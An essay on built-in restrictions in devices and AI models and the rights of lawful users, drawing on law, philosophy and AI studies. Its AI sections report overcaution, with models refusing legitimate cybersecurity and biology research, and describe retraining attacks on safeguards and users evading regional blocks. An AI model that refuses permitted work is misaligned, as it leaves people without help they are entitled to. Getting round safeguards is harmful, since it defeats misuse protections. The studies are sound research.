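# Hardware limits on prohibited uses of computers and AI, and the rights of users

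## Built-in restrictions and what it means to violate a right

A built-in restriction is a limit that a manufacturer puts in a device's hardware or firmware, or in an AI model itself, to stop certain uses, and does not intend users to remove. Phones, cars, printers and processors already have such restrictions, some for commercial reasons and some to prevent crime. They raise a question of rights because they affect everyone who uses the device, including people who never planned to do anything forbidden.

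Some scanners and image editors will not process images of banknotes because of the Counterfeit Deterrence System. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as a set of technologies that keep personal computers and digital imaging tools from capturing or reproducing the image of a protected note. The governors of the G10 central banks authorised the work in May 2000, according to the group, and several leading hardware and software makers then adopted the result voluntarily. The system detects a digital watermark in the note's artwork, according to the trade publication Currency News.

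US counterfeiting law, by contrast, depends on purpose. According to the government web page *Currency Image Use*, a person who counterfeits money "with intent to defraud" faces up to 20 years in prison. A colour illustration of a note is lawful if it is one-sided, if it is under three-quarters or over one and a half times the real size, and if its maker destroys the graphic files after their final use. The last condition implies that people can have such files for honest reasons. A watermark detector cannot detect the user's purpose. A teacher who wants a double-size, one-sided poster of a twenty-dollar bill commits no offence, but the detector can still block the poster as it would block a forgery.

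*Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013), by the law professor Michael Rich, distinguishes ordinary law enforcement, which tells people that they "shouldn't" do something, from a built-in limit, which means that they "can't". A limit that removes the choice to break the law also leaves nothing to punish. *Architectures of Control in Consumer Product Design* (Lockton, 2005) gives the example of a breathalyser wired to a car's ignition, which stops a drunk driver from setting off. Such a limit also removes the trial, where a person whom the law has misjudged would normally get to explain.

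### How a restriction stays in place

Many restrictions live in firmware, which NIST's *How Do You Protect Firmware from Attacks?* (2018) defines as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and is stored in memory that keeps its contents without power. A restriction in firmware would last only until somebody wrote replacement firmware, so manufacturers use cryptographic signatures to prevent replacement. The manufacturer signs each approved program with a secret number called the private key. The device checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to produce signatures.

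For example, when the owner switches on an iPhone, the processor immediately runs a small piece of code that the factory fixed permanently in the chip. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* calls this code the "hardware root of trust". It contains Apple's public key and checks that Apple signed the next program, the bootloader, before loading it. The bootloader then verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system, before running it. If the bootloader fails its check, the phone enters a recovery mode, and the owner has to connect it to a computer and restore the factory settings.

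A device with secure boot runs only approved system software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that system software can constrain what a chip does for as long as the software runs, so secure boot can keep a restriction in place indefinitely. The paper adds that the hardware vendor typically approves the software, and that it may be feasible to transfer this authority to someone else by revoking cryptographic keys. Secure boot uses the same check to block a thief's malware and the owner's own modifications, and whoever holds the signing key decides what counts as approved.

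Attestation extends the check to outsiders through a signed statement by a device about what software or settings it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the standard account, in which the device produces evidence about its state, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a third party relies on the result. A bank's server might reject a computer if it cannot confirm that the computer is in a good state. An owner who removed a restriction could therefore find that the device still works but that the services it depends on no longer accept it.

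A determined owner can also attack the hardware itself, with probes or a microscope. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four kinds of defence. A tamper-proof design defeats every relevant attacker, given their abilities and budgets. A tamper-resistant design makes an attack too expensive for some of them but not all. A tamper-evident design stops nobody but lets an inspector see quickly and cheaply that someone has interfered. A tamper-respondent design reacts to the interference, for instance by deleting a key the chip needs to start. In its broad sense, "tamper resistance" covers all four. Real products often fall short of tamper-proof, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the track record of hardware security features mixed at best.

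O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the work on chip security has aimed to protect users' secrets from outsiders, whereas the designers of a chip that restricts its own use have to treat the user as a possible attacker. Birkholz and colleagues describe a commercial example, in which a manufacturer wants to hide the details of a machine learning model from attackers who may include the customer who bought the device. Restrictions of this sort apply to a person's own property, but someone else has designed them to withstand that person's attempts to get around them.

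### Government mandates and private locks

Rich uses the term "impossibility structure" for government action that aims to make prohibited conduct effectively impossible. Three features distinguish it from ordinary crime prevention.

In Rich's account, the government drives an impossibility structure, either by direct command or by indirect pressure. A state would be building one if it withheld funding from carmakers who left out a speed limiter, just as it would if it required the limiter by statute.

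A built-in restriction makes the act practically impossible, not merely unwise. A camera that photographs every driver who runs a red light is a very effective deterrent, but the driver can still run the light. A mandatory device that detects the red light and applies the brakes acts directly on the car, not through the driver's reasoning.

A built-in restriction also applies to everyone, with no prior finding against anyone. When a court orders a convicted drunk driver to fit an ignition interlock, the conviction justifies the loss of liberty. A rule that puts an interlock in every new car needs another justification because it doesn't depend on a conviction. Rich also sees a benefit in restricting everyone, since police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue and can choose with prejudice, while a device that treats all drivers alike leaves no such choice. In the 1970s, US regulators briefly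 required interlocks that made it impossible to drive a new car without a seat belt, but drivers objected so strongly that Congress forbade the requirement.

Private companies impose limits of the same design without a government mandate, and the two kinds can look the same to a user. Intel sells processors on which customers must buy licences to unlock certain functions, which O'Gara and colleagues cite as a precedent for licensing AI chips. Lockton describes copy protection that prevents piracy but can also prevent a buyer from making a lawful backup or reselling software.

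Government mandates and company restrictions involve different rights. A government mandate is state action, so constitutional protections apply in the United States, and Rich adds that state involvement heightens concerns about autonomy, privacy and bodily integrity. A user who objects to a company's restriction relies mostly on ownership of the product, the contract and consumer law. The user can also, at least in principle, buy from a competitor. A mandate removes that option, which is much of the reason it is effective.

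The banknote system is a borderline case under Rich's definition. It began with central banks, but manufacturers adopted it voluntarily, which appears to keep it outside Rich's category. However, the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group says that a number of countries are considering legislation, procurement preferences and import restrictions. On Rich's broad reading of government action, any of these could make the same watermark detector an impossibility structure, even if its code did not change.

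### Infringing a right and violating it

Even if a restriction infringes one of the owner's rights, it doesn't follow that anyone has wronged the owner. In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguishes infringing a right from violating it. If a person has a right that something not happen, anyone who makes it happen infringes that right. They violate it only if they act wrongly in doing so, that is, without sufficient justification.

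In Thomson's case, a child will die without a certain drug. You own the only supply within reach and keep it in a locked box on your back porch, but you are out of town and nobody can contact you. People who break open the box and give the child the drug infringe several of your property rights, but Thomson holds that they violate none of them.

Thomson rejects the view that the rescuers act wrongly but have an excuse. Excuses are things like panic or provocation, she argues, and these rescuers may be calm. Nor could a bystander truthfully tell them that they ought not to go ahead. A more serious rival view holds that you never had a right against this break-in, only a narrower right with an exception for dying children built into it. Thomson replies that the rescuers will owe you at least part of the cost of the box and the drug, which is hard to explain if they infringed no right of yours.

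Philosophers still disagree about whether permissible infringement should be a separate category. If a justified restriction can still infringe rights, users who lose lawful uses to it have a claim to something in return, perhaps a way around the block or partial compensation. If rights already include their exceptions, such a claim is harder to justify. Thomson does not think the compensation has to be full. The rescuers need only pay you enough to make your loss equal to everyone else's, because everyone should share the burden of saving the child. By the same reasoning, a restriction that protects the whole public should not leave the entire loss to the few people whose legitimate work it blocks.

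Rights also differ in strength, which Thomson calls stringency. The child's need overrides your right to the box, but it would not override your right not to be killed. Thomson also proposes that a right is more stringent the more its holder values what it protects. If someone had to snap a toothpick on your desk to save a life, they could do it over your objection. But if you valued the drug and its box immensely, for no morally suspect reason, Thomson thinks that others would have to leave both alone. This is awkward for device restrictions because they are uniform. The same block makes no difference to most owners and seriously burdens a few, and it applies both to people who have expressly refused it and to people who were never asked.

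Thomson, following the philosopher Robert Nozick, holds that producing more good does not by itself justify infringing a right, even if infringements are counted as bad in the total. For example, you may not kill one person because a villain threatens to kill five others if you refuse. A regulator therefore cannot justify a mandate just by showing that it would prevent more violations than the number of infringements it would cause. Thomson disagrees with Nozick about property rights, which Nozick sometimes writes about as if they could never be overridden. Thomson thinks the locked box example shows that they plainly can be.

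### Three routes to justification

The distinction leaves three ways to defend a built-in restriction.

The defender can argue that no right covers the blocked act. Rich reports that US law recognises no right to commit crime, so a would-be forger almost certainly has no legal complaint against a scanner (whether people have some moral interest in being free to break a rule is a separate question). But this defence applies only to the crime itself. It doesn't justify blocking the teacher with the poster, or settle what the owner may do with the machine.

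The defender can argue that the user consented. In Thomson's case, your right is that nobody shall break into your box without your consent, so if you consent, breaking in does not infringe it. The argument is strongest when buyers know about the restriction and could have bought a device without it. A mandate usually removes that alternative, since every product carries the same limit. Buyers can also be unaware of the restriction. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group assures consumers that they will notice no difference in performance, which suggests that the burden on them is small but also makes it less plausible that they agreed to it.

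If neither argument works, the defender of the restriction has to concede that it infringes a right and give a sufficient reason for the infringement. A single proposal may need all three arguments, one each for criminals, informed buyers, and owners who have neither done wrong nor consented.

The proportionality test, familiar from constitutional and human-rights law, gives structure to the demand for a sufficient reason. It asks whether the restriction serves a legitimate aim, whether it works, whether it is the mildest measure that would work, and whether the good it protects outweighs the harm it does. Thomson's rescuers pass this test. They aim to save a child's life, the drug will do it, no other supply exists, and a broken box matters little compared with the child. The mildness requirement is more important than it seems. In an objection that Thomson writes on Nozick's behalf, the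 need for the drug overrides the owner's right only when combined with the fact that taking it is the only way to provide it. Thomson finds the question hard and does not fully resolve it. Weighing the harm against the good must also account for how stringent the infringed rights are, or it becomes the simple adding-up of harms and benefits that Thomson and Nozick reject.

Anyone judging a particular proposal has to answer several questions in order. They need to know what the restriction blocks before they can say which rights it affects, and whose rights it affects before they can weigh its drawbacks.

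1. What exactly does it block? A use restriction blocks one purpose or kind of content and leaves the device's general power intact. A capability restriction lowers what the device or model can do at all, for every purpose.
2. Does anyone have a right to do the blocked act, or an interest in being able to choose not to do it?
3. What rights does the owner have over the device itself, and did the owner give any of them up at the sale?
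4. Which lawful uses does it stop? Each of these is a false block, whether it comes from error or from design, and laws that would have 3D printers reject gun parts have to reckon with them. Does the user have an override, meaning a way past the restriction, with or without giving a reason or leaving a record?
5. Does it work against the people it is meant for, and would a milder measure do as well?
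6. Who holds the keys, and what can the restriction observe? Function creep, the later use of a restriction or its sensors for purposes other than the one that justified it, becomes easier when one party can change the rules on every device at once. The danger is plainest with an operating licence, a signed and expiring permission without which an AI chip would slow down or stop.

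## Restricting a use and restricting a capability

Proposals for built-in restrictions are usually named after a harm, such as counterfeiting or drunk driving, and an owner can learn little from the name about what the device will stop doing. Two restrictions aimed at the same harm can take very different things away from lawful users, so an assessment should begin with what the device blocks. Most proposals contain one or more of four kinds of limit.

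A use restriction blocks one purpose or kind of content. Rich gives the example of web filters that block sites hosting child pornography. The browser still opens every other site, and the computer runs as fast as before.

A capability restriction reduces what a device can do, whatever the user's purpose. Rich's speed limiter for new cars, for example, restricts a getaway driver and a parent taking a sick child to hospital equally.

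A limit on a user or place depends on who has the device or where it is. Rich suggests that phones could stop people under a restraining order from harassing their victims, while everybody else's phone would work normally. Anthropic blocks people in certain regions from using its Claude AI models, according to *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026).

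Recording a use leaves a trace that somebody can act on later, though it doesn't block the use itself. Retailers keep databases of what their customers buy, and Rich notes that somebody could repurpose these to stop people from buying the ingredients for methamphetamine or explosives. Stores would need to enforce a new rule at checkout, but they would need hardly any new data.

A single product can combine these limits. An operating licence or a location check on an AI chip restricts capability, but only for some users or in some places.

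### Why use restrictions look gentler and are harder to build

On its face, a use restriction is easier to justify than a capability restriction because it leaves every other use possible. People who never want to do the blocked thing lose nothing. The proportionality test requires the least restrictive measure that would work, so a regulator who could precisely block one forbidden act would have little justification for weakening the whole device. Some graphics cards, for example, slowed down only when they detected cryptocurrency mining, which let gamers keep full speed.

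Restricting a use has less of an advantage over restricting a capability than it seems to. To recognise a forbidden use, the device has to inspect everything its user does, including what is lawful. A speed cap, which restricts a capability, works without any information about where the driver is going or why. The losses from a use restriction also fall on the few people whose lawful work resembles the forbidden act, while a capability restriction spreads them over everyone. If Thomson is right that everyone should share the burden of a rescue, each person hurt by a narrow block may be owed more than each person hurt by a broad one.

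Engineering is the bigger obstacle, because the image, shape or program that a device receives can serve a lawful or an unlawful end. A metal tube can be a gun barrel or a piece of plumbing, which is one reason detectors of gun parts make mistakes. A device cannot measure intent, so its designers have to choose something it can detect instead, such as a watermark, a word, or a match with a known file. If that feature is also common in lawful work, the restriction will block that work too.

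### Every program except the forbidden ones

For computers, the difficulty may go beyond finding a good substitute. Doctorow (2011) argues in *The Coming War on General Computation* that nobody knows how to build a general-purpose computer that runs every program except those somebody wants to forbid.

Legislators use a rule of thumb that regulators can remove features from complex, special-purpose technologies without ruining them, but can't do the same to general-purpose ones. If someone proves that hands-free phones make driving dangerous, a legislature can ban them from cars, because a car without a hands-free phone is still a car. No legislature would respond to bank robbers' getaways by regulating wheels, because nobody can make a wheel that works for ordinary drivers but fails for robbers, and wheels are too useful to risk. Doctorow thinks computers are much more like wheels than cars,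 even though programs look like features and a request for a computer that doesn't run spreadsheets sounds modest.

Doctorow notes that a computer built into a games console or music player can still run any program, whereas a motor built into a blender cannot wash dishes. Manufacturers who try to restrict the computer anyway add software that stops its owner from installing programs, seeing which ones are running, or ending them. Doctorow calls the result "a fully functional computer with spyware on it out of the box".

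Enforcing one restriction also requires others. Suppose a company wants to sell the right to watch a film for 24 hours. It encrypts the file and supplies a program that unlocks it only during the paid period. It then has to stop customers from saving the unlocked film or finding the key hidden in the program. If some succeed, it has to stop them from sharing the film or the key, or explaining the method to others. Enforcing the limit on one file therefore means limiting what people may do with their computers and what they may publish.

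Part of this argument can be proved mathematically. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem which implies that no procedure can correctly determine how every program will behave, for example whether it will ever output a particular film. A checker that always gives an answer must therefore get some programs wrong, though its designer can choose which mistakes to favour. A device that runs only programs on an approved list will reject every forbidden program that nobody approved, but also every lawful program that nobody has submitted. Secure boot applies this approach to system software.

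So on a machine that can run any program, no restriction can block everything forbidden without also blocking something permitted, but partial blocking is still possible. Rice's theorem covers all possible programs, while a regulator may care about only a few widely used ones. The banknote detector doesn't have to analyse programs, because central banks put a recognisable mark on the notes. It could stop an office worker with a colour printer even if it didn't stop a professional forger with a press.

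Doctorow predicts that bans on particular instructions or messages will be "wholly ineffective". A 2015 column in Communications of the ACM makes a similar claim about locks that keep owners from running their own code, comparing them to safes in bank robbers' living rooms. This claim is too strong to extend to every device, because a restriction's effectiveness depends on how far a single failure spreads.

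Copy protection that stops 99% of customers may still protect nothing, because once one expert removes it from a film, everybody can download the result. Ignition interlocks don't have this weakness, because when one driver disables an interlock, other drunk drivers still can't start their cars.

Doctorow's point about cost also applies to partial blocking. The owner of a powerful software-defined radio can turn it from a baby monitor into an air traffic control transmitter by loading different software. Doctorow recounts that when the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, first considered these radios, it asked for comments on whether to require that they all be housed in locked-down computers. The aim was to prevent interference, but such a rule would have applied to any software an owner might load.

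EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing* gives a less gloomy forecast, in which general-purpose computers survive because modern technology depends on them, while storage and heavy processing move from people's laptops to the cloud. A cloud provider can refuse a job without locking the customer's own machine, since the job would run on the provider's computers. That weakens the objection based on ownership, although customers then depend more on the provider.

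### The law on tools with mixed uses

US courts faced a version of the wheel problem in *Sony v. Universal*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1984. Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony because people used its Betamax video recorder to tape the studios' films from television. The studios argued that Sony shared liability for its customers' copyright infringement because it sold them the recorders.

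The Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It borrowed a doctrine from patent law, under which the seller of an ordinary article of commerce is not liable for a buyer's infringement if the article also has substantial lawful uses. The recorder only had to be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", and the Court found that it was. Some rights holders, including sports leagues, did not object to home taping. The majority also held that recording a broadcast at home to watch it later was fair use, even without permission.

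The test protects a tool with substantial lawful uses even if most of its uses are unlawful, because letting copyright owners control the tool would give them power over activities unrelated to their copyrights. The same reasoning counts against capability restrictions, which take away lawful uses along with unlawful ones.

In his dissent, Justice Blackmun suggested that Sony might be able to build a recorder with a use restriction, which would let broadcasters jam the recording of individual programmes. There would then be a third option besides a recorder that copies everything and no recorder at all.

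*Sony* decided when a seller is liable, not whether anyone has a right to an unrestricted device, so a legislature can still require a restriction that a court would not impose. Congress did so in the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required digital audio recorders to include a system that blocks copies of copies. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court added that a company that distributes a product to promote infringement is liable even if the product has lawful uses. For device restrictions, *Sony* is most useful because it raises the right question, which is how much lawful activity a restriction would prevent along with the unlawful.

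### Limits inside an AI model

An AI model's abilities come from its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can check each request and each answer. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download them, run the model privately and retrain it.

The most common limit is refusal. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and providers often add separate filters on its inputs and outputs. The knowledge stays in the model's weights, so refusal is designed to restrict use.

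Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. This restricts a capability, because the missing knowledge is then unavailable for every purpose, including lawful ones. The restriction can be narrow, since a model trained with little material on dangerous viruses may still be excellent at law or programming.

Some developers try to make open-weight models resist retraining. This form of tamper resistance can protect either a refusal or a gap in the model's knowledge, so an assessor still has to check which one it protects.

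O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a gap in a model's knowledge resists retraining better than safeguards that developers add after training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). They targeted "proxy" knowledge, facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological threats.

They filtered the data in up to two stages. They first flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on the target topics. The strict version of the filter removed every flagged document, 8.42% of those in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final phase and restored those it classified as harmless, which reduced the share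 removed from that phase to 4.96%. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues saw no decline in unrelated abilities. When they retrained the models on text about the target topics, the gap persisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training lasted. But they found no combination of safeguards that withstood every attack, and recommend several layers of defence.

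Filtering a model's training data removes some of its knowledge but, unlike secure boot, doesn't have to block the owner's modifications. Retraining on unrelated text left the models' scores on the target topics unchanged, so an owner could adapt a filtered model to other work without removing the restriction.

Its harm to lawful users is harder to judge. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little. They counted high-school and college biology as harmless knowledge worth keeping, but left virology and medical genomics out of their tests of general ability because those subjects overlap so much with the target. The result is reassuring for a lawyer or a programmer, but less so for a vaccine researcher, who works in the area the tests left out.

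O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which a model learns from a small share of its documents. It appears not to work for broad tendencies, such as a willingness to produce toxic text. They also point out that a filtered model can still use information that someone supplies with a request. A provider that keeps its weights private could therefore give trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge, and the filtering would in practice restrict which users have the capability.

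### How far hacking skill separates from coding skill

The Chinese company Moonshot applied a similar idea to a much larger model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed cyberattack material from this open-weight model's training to limit misuse. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%.

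Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot removed security-related data at two stages of training but kept general coding tasks. Without this removal, the extra training would have raised the hacking score by 57.2 points. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Most of the gain in hacking skill therefore seems to have come with the gain in programming skill.

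The wheel problem applies here too, because a developer who wanted to remove much more of the hacking skill might have to make the model a worse programmer, and that would affect every software company that uses it. Even the 9.5-point loss hurts defenders, who look for flaws to repair them. According to Maier, Moonshot argues that open models help defenders, such as teams auditing old code that rarely gets a security review.

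According to Maier, Moonshot's stated goal was to avoid extending the limits of cyber capability with open weights, not to make a harmless model. Moonshot says the model remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A restriction with that goal can succeed at a score of 81%, but one intended to keep hacking tools from criminals would have to meet a very different standard. The assessor therefore needs to know which aim the developer claims.

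### Whether safety can be a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) doubt that developers can prevent misuse through the model itself. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to persuade them to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline, and the model never sees the web page or attachment that does the harm. A developer could therefore block all phishing emails only by making the model refuse to write emails.

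They extend the argument to biology. Most questions that a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern general laboratory work, so a model that could never help one would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. The same is true of disinformation, because someone can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context afterwards. In each case the purpose is not evident from the request, so a restriction that reliably prevents the misuse also restricts the whole activity.

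Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions for content that is a problem however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material and memorised copyrighted text. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew the example after a reader objected that a model can't determine whether the subject consented. A model can reliably block such images only by refusing to generate any intimate imagery. Narayanan and Kapoor think many developers are right to accept the loss of lawful images, whereas refusing to write any email would be hard to justify. Their position therefore implies that restricting a capability can be justified if little enough lawful use is lost.

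Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) calls the conflict between preventing misuse and preserving legitimate use the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". It argues that limits on capabilities become more justified as the possible harm grows, as defences elsewhere weaken, and as developers learn to target the limits more precisely. Email scanners already catch phishing messages, so a limit on writing emails is hard to defend. It is easier to defend a limit on helping to create a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, because there are far fewer chances to intervene later.

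Some of the factual premises from 2024 are also out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the information a bioterrorist might want from a model is readily available online, and that the practical steps are the hard part. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of virology skills on which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists in their own specialities. A model at that level may offer more than a search engine does. Narayanan and Kapoor also judged that open models added little risk in cybersecurity, but that was before any open model had solved 81% of the tasks in a test like Moonshot's. These changes strengthen the case for some limit, but the model has no more information about its user's purpose than before, so the limit will still restrict lawful users.

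Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to look for misuse afterwards, because an analyst can examine hundreds of requests from one account instead of judging each alone. Recent experience suggests this helps less than they hoped. McPhillips reports that Anthropic examined 30 days of activity and found about 35 worrying research efforts. The people in its case studies were working scientists, some of whom had evaded regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic still could not be certain whether they intended harm or were doing legitimate research.

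### Refusals that reach legitimate researchers

If models can't observe purpose, their refusals should follow the topic and wording of a request. The available measurements largely fit that prediction.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers without usable detail as refusals. The rate reached 34.3% for analysing malware and 43.8% for system hardening (closing off a computer's weaknesses before an attacker finds them). No model refused a request to analyse logs, a task that involves few words associated with attacks.

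Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of other requests. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, against 11.6% of those in which students didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such statements with attempts at deception. Honest defenders then can't improve their chances of getting help by saying they are authorised, even though authorisation is the one fact that distinguishes them from attackers.

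They call for systems that analyse intent. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, take nearly the opposite view and would judge a request by its technical substance instead of the user's stated purpose. Their framework weighs how much an answer would contribute to an attack against how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users need it. This seems the more realistic approach for a model that can't verify what users say, because an attacker can type the same assurance as a defender. It also makes the developer state openly which lawful uses it is willing to lose. A provider that can verify someone's job or employer can restrict who gets access, and intent then matters less.

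AI developers differ widely in how often their models refuse biology requests. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about designing proteins. The prompts came in sets of three that kept the task the same but changed the target, from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous organism or toxin. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Not all of the refusals were mistakes, since some targets are risky. But even the highest-risk category is based on official lists and database labels rather than the purpose of the work, and a protein that binds to a toxin could be part of a treatment.

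Weidener and colleagues also scored how well each model separated risky prompts from harmless ones, and a high refusal rate did not guarantee a high score. Grok 4.20 scored best but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 separated the prompts much less well than earlier versions did and was no better at detecting the risky ones. Nearly all refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which suggests that they came from a few standard rules rather than a judgement of each case.

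The problem persists in newer models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, describes a question about using saponin, a soap-like substance, to remove human cells from clinical samples before DNA sequencing. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The earlier Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models, and Quick, an expert in the technique, rated most of the answers at 70% or higher. One question can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a refusal may deny a legitimate researcher an answer that anyone can get from another model.

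*BioTIER* (2026) describes a choice that many developers make between refusing broad categories of biology and permitting most of it at the risk of misuse. For researchers who work in a refused category, broad refusal is hard to distinguish from a capability restriction, because they can't reach the knowledge that the weights still contain. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model coordinates a chain of automated steps, a refusal at any step stops the whole chain.

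### Classifying a proposal

An assessor can classify a restriction by working from what the device measures to what its users lose.

1. Write down what triggers the block, in terms of something the device can observe. For the banknote system this is a watermark, not counterfeiting.
2. List the lawful activities that would set off the same trigger, and ask the people who do them. If there are almost none, the proposal is a use restriction in substance as well as in name.
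3. Check what those people can still do with the device. If they can complete the work in another way, the block is narrow. If a whole line of work disappears, it is a capability restriction for them, even if other users never notice it.
4. Establish whether the limit depends on the user or the place, and what evidence the device or provider relies on to identify them.
5. If the proposal only records, find out what it would take to turn the record into a block.
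6. Classify the protective measures separately. A block on one kind of file may be narrow, while the lock that protects it prevents the owner from installing any other operating system.

Several signs suggest that a supposed use restriction is really a capability restriction:

- The trigger is a topic or a vocabulary, such as virology or the language of hacking, and not a finished product that is harmful in itself.
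- Proof of a lawful purpose makes no difference to the outcome.
- Developers measure success by a fall in a skill that lawful users also need, as with the ability to find software flaws.
- Their tests of side effects leave out the fields closest to the target.
- The restriction can't work unless the manufacturer controls all the other software on the device.

A restriction with these features, such as a refusal to generate any intimate imagery, may still be justified. But because it takes something from lawful users, its defenders have to show that the harm it prevents outweighs that loss.

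## Autonomy and the freedom to break a rule

Honest people may lose something when a scanner will not copy banknotes, because they would have obeyed the law anyway and obeying it is no longer their choice. This may be true even if the simplest defence of the scanner, that nobody has a right to forge money, answers would-be forgers.

### No right to commit a crime

The defence holds in US law, but public attitudes vary more. Rich observes that much of society would accept nearly any sacrifice to prevent the most serious crimes, while many people feel that a driver deserves a "sporting chance" against a speed trap or a red-light camera. Some jurisdictions have outlawed these methods after complaints that they were unfair.

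Rich finds two reasonable concerns behind this feeling. The first is that some criminal laws cover conduct that does too little harm to deserve punishment, or that harms only the people who choose it. Voters may tolerate such laws because they expect the police to enforce them loosely, so a device that enforces them completely makes the law stricter than voters accepted. The second is that other laws address a real harm but also cover safe conduct. A speed limit binds people who could safely drive faster, and a device that holds every car to the limit slows down many more of them than the police could.

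Loose enforcement isn't fair either, since it lets the police decide who gets away with breaking the law. If a legislature could not tolerate full enforcement of a law, it has good reason to narrow that law for everyone.

According to Rich, a would-be offender has a liberty interest worth weighing in three situations: when the offence is too minor for criminal punishment, when the law is paternalistic (it restricts people for their own good), or when the Constitution protects the conduct. Rich applies these conditions to the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, a project of the US government and carmakers. The system would measure a driver's alcohol level through the breath or skin and stop anyone over the legal limit from driving.

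Drunk driving does not clearly meet any of the conditions. It killed more than 10,000 people in the United States in 2009, almost a third of all road deaths, and the law punishes it mainly because of the danger to others. Driving has no direct constitutional protection. The only doubtful case is that of drivers just over the limit, who cause far fewer deaths than those well above it.

### Wrongs inside a protected sphere

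People may have moral rights that the law does not recognise, and some of these may protect wrongful acts. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron defended this idea in *A Right to Do Wrong* (1981). In one of his examples, a lottery winner spends everything on racehorses and champagne and gives nothing to a desperately deserving charity. In another, someone campaigns for a racist political party. Both act wrongly, and other people may tell them so, but nobody may force them to stop.

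When Waldron says that people can have a right to do wrong, he means only that others must not interfere. This sounds contradictory because "you have a right to do it" often means "it is all right for you to do it". The lottery winner in his example still has a duty to give, but the right limits what other people may do to enforce that duty.

In *The Right to Do Wrong*, a review of a book of the same name, Muñoz presents Waldron's argument for a right to do wrong, which is that rights would not truly protect our autonomy if they covered only harmless choices, such as chocolate or vanilla ice cream. Herstein (2012), in *Defending the Right to Do Wrong*, also bases the right on autonomy, and argues that people need some protected freedom to act wrongly to form their own moral character. But Herstein accepts that some objections show that this reason carries less weight, or applies less often,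 than its supporters might hope.

Neither the lottery winner nor the campaigner violates anyone else's rights, and both are making decisions central to running their own lives. These two features roughly mark the boundary of the protected sphere. Driving home drunk falls outside it because other people have a right not to face that danger, and so does passing forged money, because it cheats whoever accepts the note.

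Restrictions on preparation are harder to classify. Blocking a printer from making gun parts directly prevents only the making of the part, which comes before any shooting and injures nobody by itself. Whether the person who makes the part has wronged anyone depends on how much risk they create, and a collector creates much less than someone planning a murder. A regulator who wants to block preparation therefore needs evidence about how often it leads to harm.

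Restrictions on content can easily intrude on the protected sphere of private life. Rich cites *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the US Supreme Court protected the private possession of obscene material at home. A filter that blocked all pornography for adults would enforce a moral view about their private lives, while one that blocked only images of child sexual abuse would have a different justification, because making those images violates children's rights.

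Legislatures can also criminalize conduct within the protected sphere. Texas punished private sex between people of the same sex until the Supreme Court struck down its law in 2003. Anyone whose only defense of built-in restrictions is that nobody has a right to commit a crime would have had to accept a device that enforced the Texas law.

Pomona College's *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of teaching notes, records a student's objection that Waldron shows a right against only some kinds of interference. This matters here because a built-in restriction may or may not be one of those kinds. If one print shop refuses to print a campaigner's racist leaflets, it declines to help, and the campaigner can go elsewhere. A law that made every printer reject the leaflets would leave the campaigner with nowhere to go, which is much closer to the coercion that Waldron opposes.

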